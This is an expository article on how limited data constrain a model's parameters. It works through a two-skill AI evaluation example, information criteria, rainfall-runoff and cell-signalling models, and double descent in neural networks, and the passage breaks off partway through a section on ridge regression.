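# How Data Limit the Complexity of a Model and the Detail of AI Evaluations

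## What it takes for data to fix a model's parameters

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how observations arise. It contains unknown numbers, called parameters, which an analyst estimates from data. A finite set of data can determine only a limited number of parameters. Beyond that limit, the estimates become very uncertain or depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions. Hydrologists meet this limit when they model rivers, and biologists when they model cells. It also applies to the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), where testers want to divide behaviour into separate abilities, topic categories or types of failure. Each division adds a quantity that they must estimate from the test results.

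AI developers use the word "model" for the thing being tested, such as a language model or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Statisticians use it for the description that explains the test results. Here, "AI system" means the first and "measurement model" means the second. An AI system may contain billions of internal numbers, which its developers also call parameters, while the measurement model of its test scores has only two parameters.

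An observation is one recorded result, such as a pass or fail on one item (a single question or task in a test). A measurement model's fit is how closely its predictions match the observations. Analysts usually express fit as a likelihood, which is the probability of the observations under particular parameter values. The best-fitting values are those with the highest likelihood.

### A task that needs two skills

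Suppose every item in a test requires an AI system to find a figure in a long document and then calculate with it. The system finds the figure with probability a. Having found it, the system calculates correctly with probability b, so it passes an item with probability a × b. A tester runs 100 items and sees 42 passes.

The pair a = 0.6, b = 0.7 fits this result perfectly, as does every other pair whose product is 0.42, such as a = 0.7, b = 0.6. If the tester runs 10,000 more items of the same kind, the estimate of the product becomes very precise, but the tester still can't tell which pair is correct. All the tester can learn about each skill separately is that it is at least 0.42, because the other cannot exceed 1.

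A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. *Think before you fit* (2025), an article on models in systems biology, gives the formal condition that different parameter settings must always imply different probability distributions for the data. The two-skill test fails this condition because (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6) imply the same distribution of passes and fails.

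Ordinary regression can fail in the same way. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a straight-line relation in which the analyst has only noisy measurements of the predictor. One setting of the parameters has a slope of 1 and another has a slope of 2, with different amounts of noise. Both imply variances of 4 and 5 for the two observed variables and a covariance of 2. If the data are normally distributed with known means, these three numbers fully determine their distribution, so no amount of such data can show which slope is right.

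*Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models*, a set of research notes, points out that some models are unidentifiable only because the data are bad, and would become identifiable if someone measured further variables. The two-skill test is one such case. If the tester adds items that ask the AI system only to find the figure, the pass rate on those items gives a, and dividing 0.42 by a gives b. For example, if the AI system passes 60% of the new items, a is 0.6 and b must be 0.7.

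That step assumes that finding the figure is equally hard in both kinds of item. It also shows that identifiability depends on the measurement model and the test design together. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), a guide to software for models built from differential equations, lists common mistakes, including copying an identifiability result from a textbook example to a model with a different measurement scheme, and treating a structural failure as a software problem.

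### How precisely finite data fix a parameter

Real tests have a limited number of items, so the estimate of even an identifiable parameter has random error. The standard error is the typical size of that error, or how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeatedly drew new items of the same kind. For a pass rate p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 42 passes in 100 items, the standard error is 0.049, and the usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.32 to 0.52. With 100 times as many items and the same pass rate, the standard error is 0.005, about a tenth as large.

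The estimate of b is a ratio of two pass rates, so errors in either one affect it. With 100 two-skill items and 100 items that isolate the first skill, its standard error is 0.10, twice that of either pass rate. With only 10 items that isolate the first skill, the standard error rises to 0.20, and almost any value of b from 0.3 upwards is plausible. A tester needs about 270 items to estimate the overall pass rate with a standard error of 0.03, but about 1,100 items of each kind to estimate b with the same precision.

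A parameter is practically identifiable if the available data determine it precisely enough to be useful. In the test with 10 one-skill items, b is structurally but not practically identifiable. The Julia tutorial lists limited or noisy data, poor experimental design and weak sensitivity of the predictions to the parameter as reasons for this difference. It recommends checking structural identifiability first, which makes sense because a parameter that unlimited data could not determine cannot be estimated precisely from limited data.

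One common check is to restart the fitting procedure from many random values and see whether it always reaches the same estimates. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026), which fits biological models to data from many individuals, takes consistent convergence as a sign of practical identifiability. The original two-skill test would fail this check. A program that increases the likelihood in small steps from (0.9, 0.5) stops near (0.89, 0.47), but from (0.5, 0.9) it stops near (0.47, 0.89). Estimates can also pass the check and still be imprecise. With the 10 extra one-skill items, every starting point leads to the same best-fitting pair, but the standard error of b is still 0.20.

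### Counting parameters, and why counting fails

In *How many parameters can a model have and still be testable?*, van Santen and Bamber (1985) studied a simple counting rule for judging whether a measurement model has too many parameters for its data. Under this rule, a model is testable if and only if it has fewer parameters than observables. Observables are the separate quantities that an experiment measures, here the pass rates on the different kinds of item. "Testable" means that the predictions are narrow enough for most possible results to contradict them.

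The counting rule is reliable only for identifiable models. Suppose the tester writes two kinds of item, one about company accounts and one about weather records, that each require both skills. There are now two observables and two parameters, but both observables give the same equation, with a × b equal to the pass rate, so they can't determine a and b separately. The rule would also class the measurement model as untestable, because it doesn't have fewer parameters than observables. Yet the model predicts that the two pass rates are equal, which can be tested.

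The more general Jacobian rule corrects this problem. The Jacobian is a table with a row for each observable and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in that observable's predicted value per small change in that parameter. For an item that needs both skills, the row is (b, a), or (0.7, 0.6) at the values above. Two kinds of such items give the same row twice, so the table's rank, the number of rows left after removing any that repeat or combine others, is one. A model is testable if the largest rank its Jacobian reaches at any parameter values is smaller than the number of observables, and identifiable if that rank equals the number of parameters.

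| Kinds of item in the test | Observables | Rank | Do the data fix a and b? | Can the data contradict the measurement model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Both skills, two topics | 2 | 1 | No | Yes, if the two rates differ |
| Both skills; first skill only | 2 | 2 | Yes | Only if the two-skill rate is the higher |
| Both skills; first only; second only | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes, if the first rate is not the product of the others |

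The design in the last row is preferable because it fixes both parameters and leaves an extra observation to check the assumption that the skills multiply.

Conclusions drawn from rank can fail at special parameter values. If the AI system never finds the figure, a is zero and no number of two-skill items gives any evidence about b. Parameters can also be identifiable at special values even when the rank is too low to identify them in general. The University of Toronto's *Rules for Parameter Identifiability* include a different counting rule, for models that statisticians fit to variances and covariances. If such a model has more parameters than equations, its parameters can be identifiable at most on a set of volume zero. The two-skill test has one such point, where a = 1 and b = 1. An AI system that passes every item, however many the tester adds, must have these values.

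### Overfitting and the penalties for it

Overfitting occurs when a measurement model's parameters fit the random variation in a sample as well as its regularities. Suppose the tester sorts the 100 items into ten topics of ten items each and estimates a separate pass rate for each topic, but the AI system's true pass rate is 42% on every topic. Chance alone would give the ten observed rates a standard deviation of about 0.16, so rates of 0.2 on one topic and 0.6 on another would not be unusual. The measurement model with ten rates fits this sample better than the model with a single rate, but it predicts the next sample worse.

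Two standard formulas correct for the advantage that extra parameters give. Write L for the highest likelihood that a measurement model reaches, k for its number of parameters and n for the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

and in both cases lower is better. The purpose of AIC is to estimate fit to new data. A parameter that corresponds to nothing real lowers −2 ln L by about 1 on the sample in hand, through luck, and raises it by about 1 on a fresh sample. The penalty of 2 makes up for both. BIC has another purpose. It approximates the probability of the data under the measurement model as a whole, averaged over all the parameter values that were plausible beforehand. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, a study that compares eight models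 of how people predict sequences, writes the logarithm of that probability as ln L − (k/2) ln n. Multiplying by −2 gives BIC (the paper misprints the factor as −1/2).

For the ten topics, AIC favours the separate rates only if they lower −2 ln L by more than 18, and BIC only if they lower it by more than 41. When the topics are in fact equal, chance alone lowers it by about 9, so both criteria will usually keep the single rate. They may also keep it when the topics differ a little, because one hundred items are too few to show the difference. A tester who then reports that the AI system is equally good at all ten topics has misread the result.

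Neither formula is a test of identifiability, and both take the number k at face value. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how badly that can go wrong. His function

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

has one adjustable parameter, α, and with a suitable value it passes as close as one likes to any list of numbers at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. (The whole number τ sets the precision.) Boué uses it to draw animals, to produce small colour pictures and to play a voice that speaks the words "Hello world".

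In the simpler first version of his method, Boué writes each data point as a string of τ binary digits, joins the strings end to end, and reads the result as a single number between 0 and 1. Doubling that number and dropping the whole part shifts its digits one place to the left, so τ doublings bring the next data point to the front. A thousand points at eight binary digits each need a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué says that the parameter stores the data without learning anything from them, and that the function is useless for predicting the next point. The function still looks very simple if we only count parameters, because it has just one. A measurement model's flexibility depends on its equation as well as its number of parameters.

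### Ability minus difficulty

Many measurement models of tests replace the raw probabilities a and b with an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each item. The logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, turns the difference into a chance of success:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 0.5. It is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, 0.88 when it is two units above, and 0.27 when it is one unit below.

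This formula has its own identifiability problem, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. For example, a pass rate of 0.42 means that ability minus difficulty is −0.32, which could come from an ability of 0 and a difficulty of 0.32, or an ability of 5 and a difficulty of 5.32. Analysts choose the zero point by convention, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. This is harmless as long as nobody compares abilities from two tests with separate zero points.

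The curve also affects precision. If the difficulties are known, 100 items exactly at an AI system's level give its ability a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items four units below that level, which the system passes 98% of the time, give a standard error of 0.75. Fisher information measures how much an observation contributes to the precision of an estimate, and very easy and very hard items provide little of it.

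### The dispute over parsimony

The examples so far seem to favor simple measurement models when data are limited. Many scientists draw that conclusion, and their preference for simpler models is called parsimony. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review in PNAS, describes the usual reason, which is that each extra component only loosely connected to measurements makes a model harder to train and its estimates less robust and harder to interpret.

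The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees, writing that he knows of no good general justification for parsimony and that a model of a complicated phenomenon should in principle keep expanding. He addresses small samples with priors. A prior is the probability distribution that a Bayesian analyst assigns to a parameter before seeing the data, and combining it with the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. In a large model with good priors, most parameters stay close to prior knowledge while data are scarce and move away from it as data accumulate. A parameter tightly constrained by its prior adds much less than one to what statisticians call the effective number of parameters. Gelman concedes that analysts easily lose control of large models on small data sets, and that in practice he too starts with simple models.

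The two-skill test shows when his answer works. Suppose earlier experience with similar AI systems justifies a prior for a centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. That prior provides about as much information as 96 items that isolate the first skill. Combined with the original 100 two-skill items, it yields an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.10. The prior supplies the information the items lack, so the measurement model does not need fewer parameters.

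If there is no such experience, the analyst might give a and b flat priors, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The software will still print an answer. However many two-skill items the tester runs, the estimate of a settles at about 0.65, with a 90% range from 0.44 to 0.96. It settles there because of the shape of the prior, not because anything the AI system did distinguished one skill from the other. An informative prior can do more harm, because such data cannot correct it. If a is really 0.84 and b is 0.5, a prior for a centred on 0.6 leads to an estimate of 0.7 for b, and more two-skill items make the analyst more confident in that wrong estimate.

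A commenter in *Gelman Against Parsimony*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, generalises the complaint. The commenter argues that unless the uncertainty in the prior is small relative to the amount of information the data carry about the parameters, the posterior will be little more than a copy of the prior and the analysis will change hardly anyone's mind. This is fair as a warning about wide priors on many parameters. Gelman's proposal depends on priors that rule out many parameter values.

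Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, makes the trade-off exact for some cases. Taking logarithms turns the product a × b into a sum, and one of his examples is a single noisy observation of a sum of two unknown numbers, θ and λ. If the noise has variance 1, the observation carries

½ ln(1 + var(θ) / (1 + var(λ)))

units of information about θ, where var(θ) and var(λ) are the variances of the two priors. Let var(θ) be 9. With λ known to be zero, the information is 1.15. Give λ a prior as wide as that of θ, and it falls to 0.32. Widen the prior on λ further and it approaches zero. With a tight prior on λ, of variance 0.1, it is still 1.11. So an extra parameter costs almost nothing if the analyst already knows roughly what it is.

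Cademartori's main theorem concerns model expansion, which adds parameters to a base model while keeping that model as a special case. Under certain technical conditions, expansion tends to weaken the identification of the original parameters or make it harder to detect a bad fit from the data, and expansions that avoid one of these harms run a greater risk of the other. The theorem gives bounds that may be loose, and Cademartori does not expect them to carry over directly to every model and data set. He also describes how priors that link the parameters to one another can remove the trade-off, even when they contain little information about any single parameter.

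Cademartori's simulated example resembles a test with many small categories. He draws two measurements from each of 20 groups and estimates the overall mean. A base model that treats all groups as identical gives a fairly precise answer, with between 2% and 10% probability that the mean is too small to matter. An expanded model lets the groups differ, and that probability at least triples, to more than 30% in the worst of three data sets. The base model's precision is not a good reason to prefer it, because its assumption that the groups are identical is implausible. Cademartori uses the expanded model to compare two plans for further sampling that cost the same: eight more measurements from each old group, or two from each of 20 new groups. The old groups were the better choice for one data set, the new groups were better for another, and the two plans did equally well on average for the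 third.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "parsimony." Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by constraints, where a model can accommodate few patterns of data, from parsimony by components, where it contains few meaningful parts such as causes or mechanisms. The two often go together, because an adjustable part usually adds flexibility, but a model can have one without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions. Boué's function has a single parameter and can accommodate any pattern of data. Gelman's large models have many components, but good priors constrain them.

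Dubova and colleagues add that scientists with little data don't always need to simplify their models. Very flexible models sometimes predict well from few observations, and climate scientists combine the forecasts of dozens of models without choosing a single true one. A model can predict well even when the data don't determine its parameters. In the two-skill test, every pair of values for a and b whose product is 0.42 gives the same correct forecast for the next hundred items. A company that only wants to know how often its AI system will pass such items doesn't need to know a and b separately. If its engineers have to decide whether to work on search or on arithmetic, they need both values, and someone has to write items that require only one skill.

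## Two scientific models: a river's flow and a cell's signalling

The two-skill test needed new items because its pass rate could not separate one skill from the other. Hydrologists have the same problem with rivers, because a gauge measures only the total flow. Some of that water ran over the surface, some seeped through the soil and some spent months underground. A hydrologist who writes an equation for each route has to estimate all the equations' parameters from records of rainfall, temperature and streamflow.

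Jakeman and Hornberger (1993), in *How Much Complexity Is Warranted in a Rainfall-Runoff Model?*, asked how many parameters rainfall and streamflow records can determine. An earlier study gave them reason to expect a low number. Hornberger and others had built a 13-parameter model of processes they knew from fieldwork to be important, and found that rainfall and streamflow data could not determine the parameters and that four seemed to be enough.

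### How many storages a streamflow record supports

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a stream. Jakeman and Hornberger studied two catchments in Australia, two in Scotland, two in North Carolina and a small experimental one in China. The largest covers about 90 square kilometres and the smallest 490 square metres. They used one year of daily data for each catchment except the Chinese one, for which they used readings taken every six minutes during a single storm.

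Their model has two parts. The first corrects for rain that never reaches the stream. It keeps a running index of how wet the catchment is, and multiplies each day's rain by that index to get the "excess rainfall":

wetness today = c × rain today + (1 − 1/τ) × wetness yesterday

excess rainfall = rain today × wetness today

If τ is 20 days, the index falls by 5% on a day without rain. Another parameter makes the catchment dry faster in warm weather. The value of c is chosen so that the year's total excess rainfall equals the water that left through the stream.

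The second part turns excess rainfall into streamflow. It is linear, so twice the excess rainfall gives twice the flow. The water passes through one or more storages, each of which releases a fixed fraction of its contents per day. With two storages side by side, one quick and one slow, the whole model has seven parameters, six of which the analyst must estimate. In Orroral Valley, the largest catchment, the quick storage has a time constant of 1.6 days and the slow one about 97 days. Ten days after a storm, the quick storage has released over 99% of its water and the slow storage about 10%.

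Jakeman and Hornberger then tried other arrangements of storages. These are their results for the Kirkton stream in Scotland, where fit is the share of the variation in daily flow that the model explains:

| Storages | Parameters in the linear part | Fit | Average parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0.728 | 0.175% |
| Two in series | 3 | 0.728 | 292% |
| Two in parallel | 4 | 0.733 | 0.278% |
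| Three in series | 4 | 0.740 | 4.5% |
| One in series, two in parallel | 5 | 0.742 | 837% |
| Three in parallel | 6 | 0.746 | 19,528% |

The error measure is an average of squared relative errors, so its square root gives the typical standard error relative to a parameter's value. This standard error is about 5% of the value with two parallel storages and about 14 times the value with three. Adding the third storage improves the fit by 0.013 but makes the parameters too uncertain to describe the catchment.

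The reason is that sums of decaying flows look alike. Suppose two flows start at the same size, with time constants of 30 and 40 days. Their sum never differs from a single flow with a time constant of 35 days by more than half a percent of the starting value. A model that leaves a quarter of the variation in daily flow unexplained cannot detect so small a difference. Jakeman and Hornberger also tested their method on synthetic data generated from three components. Even with no error in the excess rainfall, the method could recover all three only when the noise in the streamflow was impractically low.

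In all six catchments with daily data, going beyond two parallel storages improved the fit by at most 0.013. In one of the Australian catchments, a third parallel storage lowered the fit slightly, from 0.787 to 0.785, while the parameter error rose from 0.1% to 366%. The case for exactly two storages is less clear. At Kirkton, a single storage does almost as well, because only about 15% of the water takes the slow route, and three storages in series fit a little better than two in parallel, with errors that some analysts would tolerate. The study does establish that a year of daily records is enough to determine about half a dozen parameters, but not 13.

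The Chinese catchment shows that measuring flow at more points lets modellers identify more components. Its builders had dug a trench at the foot of the slopes and installed troughs that collect water separately at the surface and at several depths. Jakeman and Hornberger could identify five components in total when they fitted each trough's flow separately, but only two when they added the flows together, as an ordinary stream gauge does. They conclude that a modeller needs flow measurements at about every second storage, and that maps of soil and terrain would not help much, because the analyst would still have to estimate each storage's behaviour from the flow. They don't recommend that hydrologists abandon detailed physical models, which can offer insight even when nobody can estimate their parameters.

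van Dijk (2010), in *Selection of an appropriately simple storm runoff model*, returned to the question with 260 Australian catchments. He looked at a different part of the problem: how much of a storm's rain becomes storm runoff in the first place, which Jakeman and Hornberger had handled with their wetness correction. He tried equations with up to six free parameters, judged them by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and found that two or three were best. The third, the amount of rain lost at the start of a storm, could be set to 8 millimetres everywhere without much harm.

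Even a parameter that the data determine can be hard to interpret. Van Dijk discusses a widely used formula in which runoff equals P × P/(P + S), where P is the rain left after initial losses and S is a parameter estimated from the records. Hydrologists can read S as the fastest rate at which the soil absorbs water, as the amount of water the soil can hold, or as a measure of how well the catchment drains. All three readings give the same formula and therefore the same predictions, so streamflow data can't distinguish between them, and fieldwork is needed to show what S measures.

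### A signalling network with 48 unknown rates

A cell biologist would find two or three parameters absurdly few, because dozens of reactions are known and there is good evidence that each one occurs. Unlike the hydrologists, Brown, Hill and colleagues kept them all in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*. They modelled a line of rat tumour cells that respond differently to two proteins. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells multiply, while nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them turn into nerve cells. Both activate a protein called Erk inside the cell, but EGF does so briefly and NGF for much longer.

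The model consists of 28 differential equations with 48 parameters, mostly reaction rates that nobody had measured precisely. The data were 68 points from 14 time series, which four laboratories had produced in seven experiments. Because the laboratories used different units, Brown and colleagues also had to fit 11 scale factors, which makes 59 fitted numbers for 68 data points. Having fewer unknowns than observations was not enough to determine the reaction rates, since even the best-determined one was uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

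### Fisher information in two dimensions

The Fisher information matrix shows what such data do determine. It extends the Fisher information of a single parameter to many parameters. For an example with two parameters, suppose a protein binds to a partner at one rate and separates from it at another. Let p and q be the natural logarithms of the two rates. Logarithms are convenient because an error of 0.1 in p is an error of about 10% in the binding rate, whatever its units.

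One experiment measures how much of the protein is bound once the reaction has settled. This depends only on the ratio of the rates, and therefore only on p − q. Suppose the experiment estimates p − q with a standard error of 0.1. A second, very crude experiment measures the overall speed, (p + q)/2, with a standard error of 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 150 in the speed.

The first step is to write down the Jacobian, whose rows here are (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), and to divide each row by its measurement's standard error. This gives (10, −10) for the first experiment and (0.1, 0.1) for the second. The second step combines the rows. If yᵢ is the predicted value of measurement i, σᵢ its standard error, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the parameters, the entry of the matrix for parameters j and k is

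Iⱼₖ = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²) × (∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ) × (∂yᵢ/∂θₖ)

In the example, both diagonal entries are 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 and both off-diagonal entries are −100 + 0.01 = −99.99.

The third step is to find the matrix's eigenvectors, the combinations of parameters whose estimates have independent errors. The standard error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/√λ. Here one eigenvector points along p − q, with an eigenvalue of 200 and a standard error of 0.07. The other points along p + q, with an eigenvalue of 0.02 and a standard error of 7.

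On a graph with p on one axis and q on the other, the values that fit the data form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, 100 times as long as it is wide. The ellipse covers a wide range of both p and q, so each rate has a standard error of 5, or a factor of about 150. But if q stays fixed, p can move by only about 0.1 before the fit gets noticeably worse. The data are very sensitive to each rate but can't determine either one, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

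Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 48 rates, using a closely related matrix. For 37 of the rates, doubling or halving that rate alone made the fit noticeably worse. When the other rates could be adjusted to compensate, all 48 were uncertain by a factor of 1,000 or more.

### What "sloppy" means

Brown and colleagues call the well-determined combinations stiff and the others soft. About 80% of the combinations in their model were soft, and could vary more than tenfold while the model still fitted the data. The stiffest was roughly the ratio between the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, and the rates that switch them on. Mutations in these two proteins are known to cause cancer. The fitting procedure did not use that fact, so the proteins' appearance in the stiffest combination is some evidence that the stiff combinations correspond to something real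 in the cell.

A model is sloppy if the eigenvalues of its Fisher information matrix are spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten, with no gap between important and unimportant parameter combinations. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, a survey by Gutenkunst and colleagues, found this pattern in all 17 models it examined. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) lists more cases, including models of insect flight and particle accelerators.

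People often use "sloppy" to mean "practically unidentifiable", but *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two. Sloppiness concerns the spread of the eigenvalues, and practical identifiability concerns their size. Repeating both binding experiments 10,000 times would multiply both eigenvalues by 10,000. The ellipse would keep its shape, but each rate would have a standard error of 0.05, which is good enough for most purposes.

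White and colleagues also cite a procedure that removes the least important parameters from the 48-parameter model one at a time. The resulting 18-parameter model still accounts for the original signalling data. Its eigenvalues are all above 1, which means that the data fix each combination of its parameters to within a factor of three. The eigenvalues of the full model span more than 16 powers of ten.

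### Predictions from parameters that nobody knows

Because the rates were so uncertain, Brown and colleagues made predictions from many sets of rates instead of one. A computer program moved at random through the possible values and sampled sets more often the better they fitted the data. From more than 15,000 sets, the team kept 704 that were far enough apart in the sequence to count as independent. To predict the result of a new experiment, they ran the model with all 704 and looked at the spread of the answers. The data don't determine the result if the spread is wide, but a narrow spread gives a definite prediction, which the experiment can refute.

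The modellers tested this on a protein called PI3K. They had expected that PI3K kept the response to EGF short, so that blocking it would make Erk stay active and turn EGF into a signal for cells to become nerve cells. To their surprise, the 704 versions of the model consistently predicted that the response would stay short with PI3K blocked. When the team treated real cells with a drug that blocks PI3K, the response did stay short. The agreement was qualitative, since the experiment shows whether Erk stays active but not precisely how much. Still, this was a better test than most because the prediction contradicted what the modellers believed.

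The spread also showed that one prediction was weaker. The model suggested that disabling another protein, Rap1, would cut short the response to NGF. This matched an earlier experiment, but the predicted curves were ambiguous at two standard deviations. A single best-fitting set of rates would not have shown this ambiguity.

*Optimal Experimental Design*, a set of lecture slides (Transtrum, 2017), explains that this works only if the new experiment carries the same information as the existing data. In the binding example, anything that depends on the ratio of the rates can be predicted to about 10%. But the time that binding takes to settle is uncertain by a factor of about 150, and successful predictions based on the ratio don't make predictions of the settling time more reliable.

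### Can better experiments fix every rate?

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded from sloppiness that modellers should focus on the quality of their predictions rather than on parameter values. Even when they assumed noise-free, continuous measurements of every substance in each model, the eigenvalues spanned more than six powers of ten. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, thought this too pessimistic. The earlier work had included very little variation in what the experimenter does to the cell.

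A second experiment can pin down combinations of parameters that the first left uncertain. On the two-parameter graph, a second thin ellipse that crosses the first at an angle leaves only a small region where they overlap, while one along the same diagonal barely reduces the uncertainty. To find experiments that complement each other in this way, Apgar and colleagues simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the 48-parameter signalling model, combining different doses of EGF and NGF with hundredfold increases or reductions in up to three of the cell's proteins. The best single experiment fixed 29 of the 48 independent combinations of parameters to within 10%. When they built up a set by repeatedly adding the experiment that helped most, five experiments were enough to fix all 48 parameters to within 10%.

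These experiments assumed far more data than anyone had collected. Apgar and colleagues treated the measurements as effectively continuous in time, and White and colleagues put the total at 7,000 data points, about 100 times as many as Brown and colleagues had. Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna, in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, objected that part of the improvement came from this increase. They must be right, since 100 times as much data of the same kind reduces standard errors by a factor of ten. But the choice of experiments also mattered. When Apgar and colleagues instead added experiments at random, or added those that were most informative on their own, neither method fixed all 48 parameters even with 20 experiments, four times as many as in the chosen set. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Comment on “Sloppy models,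 parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, maintained that the parameters are knowable in principle and that large uncertainties come from the choice of experiments.

White and colleagues raised a more serious problem. Apgar's team had only calculated what the five experiments would reveal if the 48-parameter model were exactly true, without performing them. The model is not exactly true. For instance, it uses a standard shortcut for enzyme reactions that skips the stage where the enzyme and its target are joined.

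To see whether this matters, White and colleagues built a more detailed model that includes the missing stage and has 70 parameters. They treated it as the real cell and chose its parameters so that the shortcut would be accurate to within 10% for each individual reaction. Then they used the detailed model to generate data for Apgar's five experiments and fitted the 48-parameter model to those data. If the simpler model had been adequate, the total squared error, measured in units of the noise, would have been about 7,000. It was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000.

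The fitted rates still looked precise. White and colleagues calculate that, even after allowing for the bad fit, the rates were uncertain by less than 40%, whereas some had been uncertain by a factor of a million before. But the model's predictions were now useless. The simulated measurements had errors of 10%, and the misfit raised the effective error to about 40%, which covers nearly the whole range of activity that a protein can have. The extreme conditions that made it possible to estimate the 48 parameters had also made the omitted details matter. White and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 60 parameters to fit the new data, and the five experiments would not determine all the parameters of the 70-parameter version, so the search for experiments would have to start again.

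The first case is a simulation in which one model stands in for reality, while White and colleagues' second case uses real animals. A six-parameter model of how cells repair damaged DNA described the survival of cells in the intestines of mice after two unequal doses of radiation. In 19 experiments, survival depended on whether the larger dose came first, and the model reproduced this, though its parameters were very uncertain. White and colleagues searched 21,870 possible experiments for ones that would determine the parameters, and carried out nine of them, along with seven repeats. They estimated that the model's error relative to the measurement noise rose from 0.76 ± 0.41 in the original data to 2.0 ± 0.33 with all 35 experiments. With the added data, the model could no longer reproduce the effect of the order of the doses.

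Two cases don't show that this always happens. White and colleagues speculate that many complex systems have no sharp line between details that matter and details that don't, so any model of them will either have some poorly determined parameters or leave out something important. Their narrower result is enough to qualify Apgar's. A calculation that assumes the model is true can show which experiments would determine its parameters, but not whether the model will fit the data from those experiments. A failure to fit is also useful, because the measurements that fit worst indicate where to look for the missing mechanism.

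White and colleagues recommend searching only among experiments for which the model is likely to be accurate. They also mention choosing experiments to narrow a particular prediction while leaving the parameters uncertain. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* tested a method of this second kind on a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells. The method narrowed both the predictions and the parameters better than one based on the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix describes the region of good fit as an ellipse around the best estimate, which is inaccurate when that estimate is unreliable. But the data in this comparison again came from the model under study, so it did not test how the methods perform when the model is wrong.

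## Neural networks with more parameters than training examples

A year of daily flow records can determine about half a dozen parameters, yet neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and its parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between them. The success of these networks seems to contradict the limit described so far. Whether there is a contradiction depends on whether the data are supposed to determine the network's predictions or what goes on inside it.

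### Double descent

The textbook view is that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model gains parameters and then rising as the model overfits. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve to larger models than it usually covers. They used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a simple network whose first layer is set randomly and then kept fixed. Each unit in that layer computes one feature of the image, and training sets only the weights on these features.

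Error on new images fell at first, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training image. This is the interpolation threshold, where the network can first fit its training data exactly. A network at the threshold was useless for classifying new digits. With more features the error fell again, eventually to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent.

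They found a similar curve for a network in which training adjusted every weight. It had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one per digit, so a network with H hidden neurons had 795H + 10 parameters. It had to fit ten output values for each of the 4,000 training images, or 40,000 values in total. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden neurons.

Their explanation starts from the fact that, beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. For the random-feature network, the fitting procedure finds the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding features makes more exact fits possible, so the smallest norm goes down. In a demonstration with ten data points, the norm (scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother.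 Smooth curves tend to suit real data. For networks in which every weight is adjustable, Belkin and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with a conjecture that common training methods also tend to produce small norms.

### The effective number of parameters

A regression with three features and two observations has more parameters than data. Suppose the features are (2, 1, 0) for the first observation and (2, 0, 1) for the second. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, −2) to the three coefficients changes neither prediction, so these data can't determine the coefficients.

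Ridge regression still gives a single answer. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With λ = 1, the predictions for the two observations are

ŷ₁ = 0.7y₁ + 0.2y₂

ŷ₂ = 0.2y₁ + 0.7y₂

A method is a linear smoother if its predictions are weighted sums of the observed outcomes, with weights that don't depend on those outcomes. The weights form the smoothing matrix, which for this regression has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Each diagonal entry is the amount a prediction changes when its own observation increases by one unit. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace), which is 1.4 for this regression.

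For ridge regression the trace also equals

Σⱼ eⱼ / (eⱼ + λ)

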